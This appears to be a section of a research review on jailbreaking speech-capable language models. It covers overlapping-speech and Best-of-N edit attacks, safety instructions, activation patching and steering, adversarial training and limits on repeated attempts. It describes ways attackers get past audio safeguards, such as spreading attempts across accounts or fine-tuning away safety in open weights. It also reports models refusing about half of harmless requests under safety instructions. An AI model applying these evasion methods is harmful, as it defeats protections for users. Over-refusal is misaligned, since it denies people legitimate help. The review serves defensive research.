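Guards for speech may also miss harmful content in more complex recordings. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (2026) tested overlapping speech, dialogues and mixtures of speech with other sounds. These attacks succeeded 66% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety guardrails fully enabled. They involve much more than changing one recording, so the 66% is not an estimate of how often simple edits succeed. The paper's guard, SALMONN-Guard, examines speech, other sounds and text together.

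### Safety instructions

Feng and colleagues instructed the models to answer harmless requests normally, including those on sensitive topics, and to refuse harmful ones briefly. This lowered the average success rate of attacks that change delivery or language from 45.8% to 9.8%, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Results varied widely between models.

| Model | Changed delivery or language | Harmless requests refused |
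|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 55% → 1% | 6% → 53% |
| Voxtral Small 24B | 66% → 5% | 1% → 51% |
| MiDashengLM 7B | 60% → 23% | 5% → 14% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat 8B | 44% → 13% | 14% → 26% |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 12% → 22% | 56% → 75% |

With the instruction, Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral Small became much safer, but mainly because they refused far more requests of every kind. MiDashengLM and Fun-Audio-Chat balanced safety and refusals better. On MOSS-Audio 4B, the instruction made both worse. It also raised the success rate of content dilution on Voxtral Small from 39% to 50%. Developers therefore have to test an instruction on the particular model they use.

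The benign refusal rates probably overstate how often ordinary users would be refused, because some of the harmless requests resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a joke letter telling a friend they have won the lottery. But instructions can also interfere with everyday tasks. In the ALMGuard experiments, a reminder to behave responsibly raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 6.9% to 33.1%, probably because the model refused to transcribe some recordings. AdaShield, the strongest instruction that Peng and colleagues tested, lowered accuracy on spoken multiple-choice questions by up to 6.3 points, while filters on the answers had little effect on accuracy.

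An attacker who edits at random doesn't need to know about the instruction, since repeated attempts will find any versions that still work. The 9.8% is therefore a fair measure of 20 random attempts, but it doesn't cover thousands of attempts or an attacker who concentrates on the languages and voices that the instruction protects least.

### Changing the model's activations

Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, tried to repair the damage from a gradient attack by changing neuron activations inside the model. They measured how much each neuron's activation differs between a clean recording and its attacked version, averaged over the length of the clip. They then replaced the activations of the most affected neurons with those from the clean recording, a technique called activation patching.

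The table compares patching with simpler defences on Qwen2-Audio. Answer quality is scored from 1 to 10, and the word error rates are for clear speech.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Answer quality | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.6% |
| Weak white noise | 97.6% | 5.96 | 7.3% |
| Noise-removal program | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.4% |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 99.9% | 6.41 | 2.9% |
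| Patching 5% of language-model neurons | 96.3% | 6.80 | 3.2% |

Patching preserved answer quality better than noise or noise removal, but the comparison of safety is unfair. When Djanibekov and colleagues measured how many attacks each method stopped, they took the replacement activations from the original clean recording, which a real defender would not have. A defender would have to estimate a clean version with the noise-removal program, as the researchers did when they measured answer quality. A keyword search also counted any answer without signs of compliance, even a meaningless one, as a stopped attack. Patching triples the computation per request.

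A defence that stops gradient attacks doesn't necessarily stop plain edits, although the researchers argue that it will stop weaker attacks too. Removing noise from a recording that has been sped up or raised in pitch does not recover the original voice. The researchers also prepared their attacks without the defence in place, so they didn't test it against an attacker who knows about it.

Steering needs no clean recording. It adds a fixed direction to the activations in a layer,

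h′ = h + α · r,

where h is the original activation, r is the refusal direction and α sets the strength. Since changed delivery weakened the refusal signal in Qwen2-Audio, restoring that signal could help whatever the edit was. *SARSteer* (2026) reports that steering methods from text models fail on audio because the two kinds of input produce very different activations. According to Feng and colleagues, it instead compares activations for harmful requests with those for the same kind of input plus a refusal.

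This finding seems at odds with Foo and Lee's result on Qwen2.5-Omni, where removing a direction computed from text also suppressed spoken refusals. Removing a signal may be easier than adding the right amount of it, and the models may also differ.

### Training on edited speech

If edits work because safety training covered too little unusual speech, the most direct remedy is to include such speech in training. A developer can apply random edits T to harmful requests x and harmless requests z, and minimise the average of

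L(M(T(x)), refusal) + L(M(T(z)), helpful answer).

Without the second term, the model can learn to refuse anything that sounds strange. Yang, Qu and colleagues report in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* that it is hard to improve safety through ordinary fine-tuning without making models refuse too many harmless requests. They propose changing how the model internally represents harmful and harmless requests.

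Adversarial training trains a model on gradient attacks instead of random edits. According to Feng and colleagues, Alexos and colleagues (2025) trained a speech model on attacked recordings and made it safer than standard safety training did. Protection against optimised perturbations may not extend to changes in speed or echo, because these alter the recording very differently.

Qian and Li recommend including different deliveries of the same request in both safety training and testing. Signal edits are easy to generate for this purpose, but a realistic range of voices and emotions is harder to produce. For plain edits, the best evidence for this approach is indirect and comes from the resistance of Google's phone-call recogniser to the Kenansville attack.

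An attacker who knows which edits a developer used in training can try others. A fair test would therefore leave some kinds of edit out of training, for example by training on speed changes and added noise and testing on reverberation.

### Limiting repeated attempts

Best-of-N depends on many attempts, so a provider can make it harder by blocking or slowing users who keep sending the same request. Because the edits leave the wording unchanged, clips that a speech recogniser can still transcribe accurately will have nearly identical transcripts, which a program can count. Heavily distorted clips would be harder to match, and an attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts.

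Peng and colleagues did not test such a limit, but they counted how many attempts successful Best-of-N attacks needed. The average was 57.7 without a defence, 105.5 with the AdaShield instruction and 118.1 with Azure's filter. These averages leave out requests that did not succeed within 600 attempts, so they probably understate how much the defences slow an attacker.

Blocking users after 57 attempts would still stop far fewer than half of successful attacks, because a few difficult requests raise the average number of attempts. For example, if first successes were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 600 attempts, the average would be about 94, but half would come within the first 25. An effective limit would have to be much lower than the average, but it could also block people who repeat themselves because the model misheard them.

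Limiting the number of attempts does not stop an attack that works the first time, as a single panicked-sounding recording did for 38 of 95 requests on Qwen2-Audio. People who run an open model on their own computers can also make as many attempts as they like, without a guard or a safety instruction. The only protections left are in the model's weights, and an attacker can try to remove these through further training.
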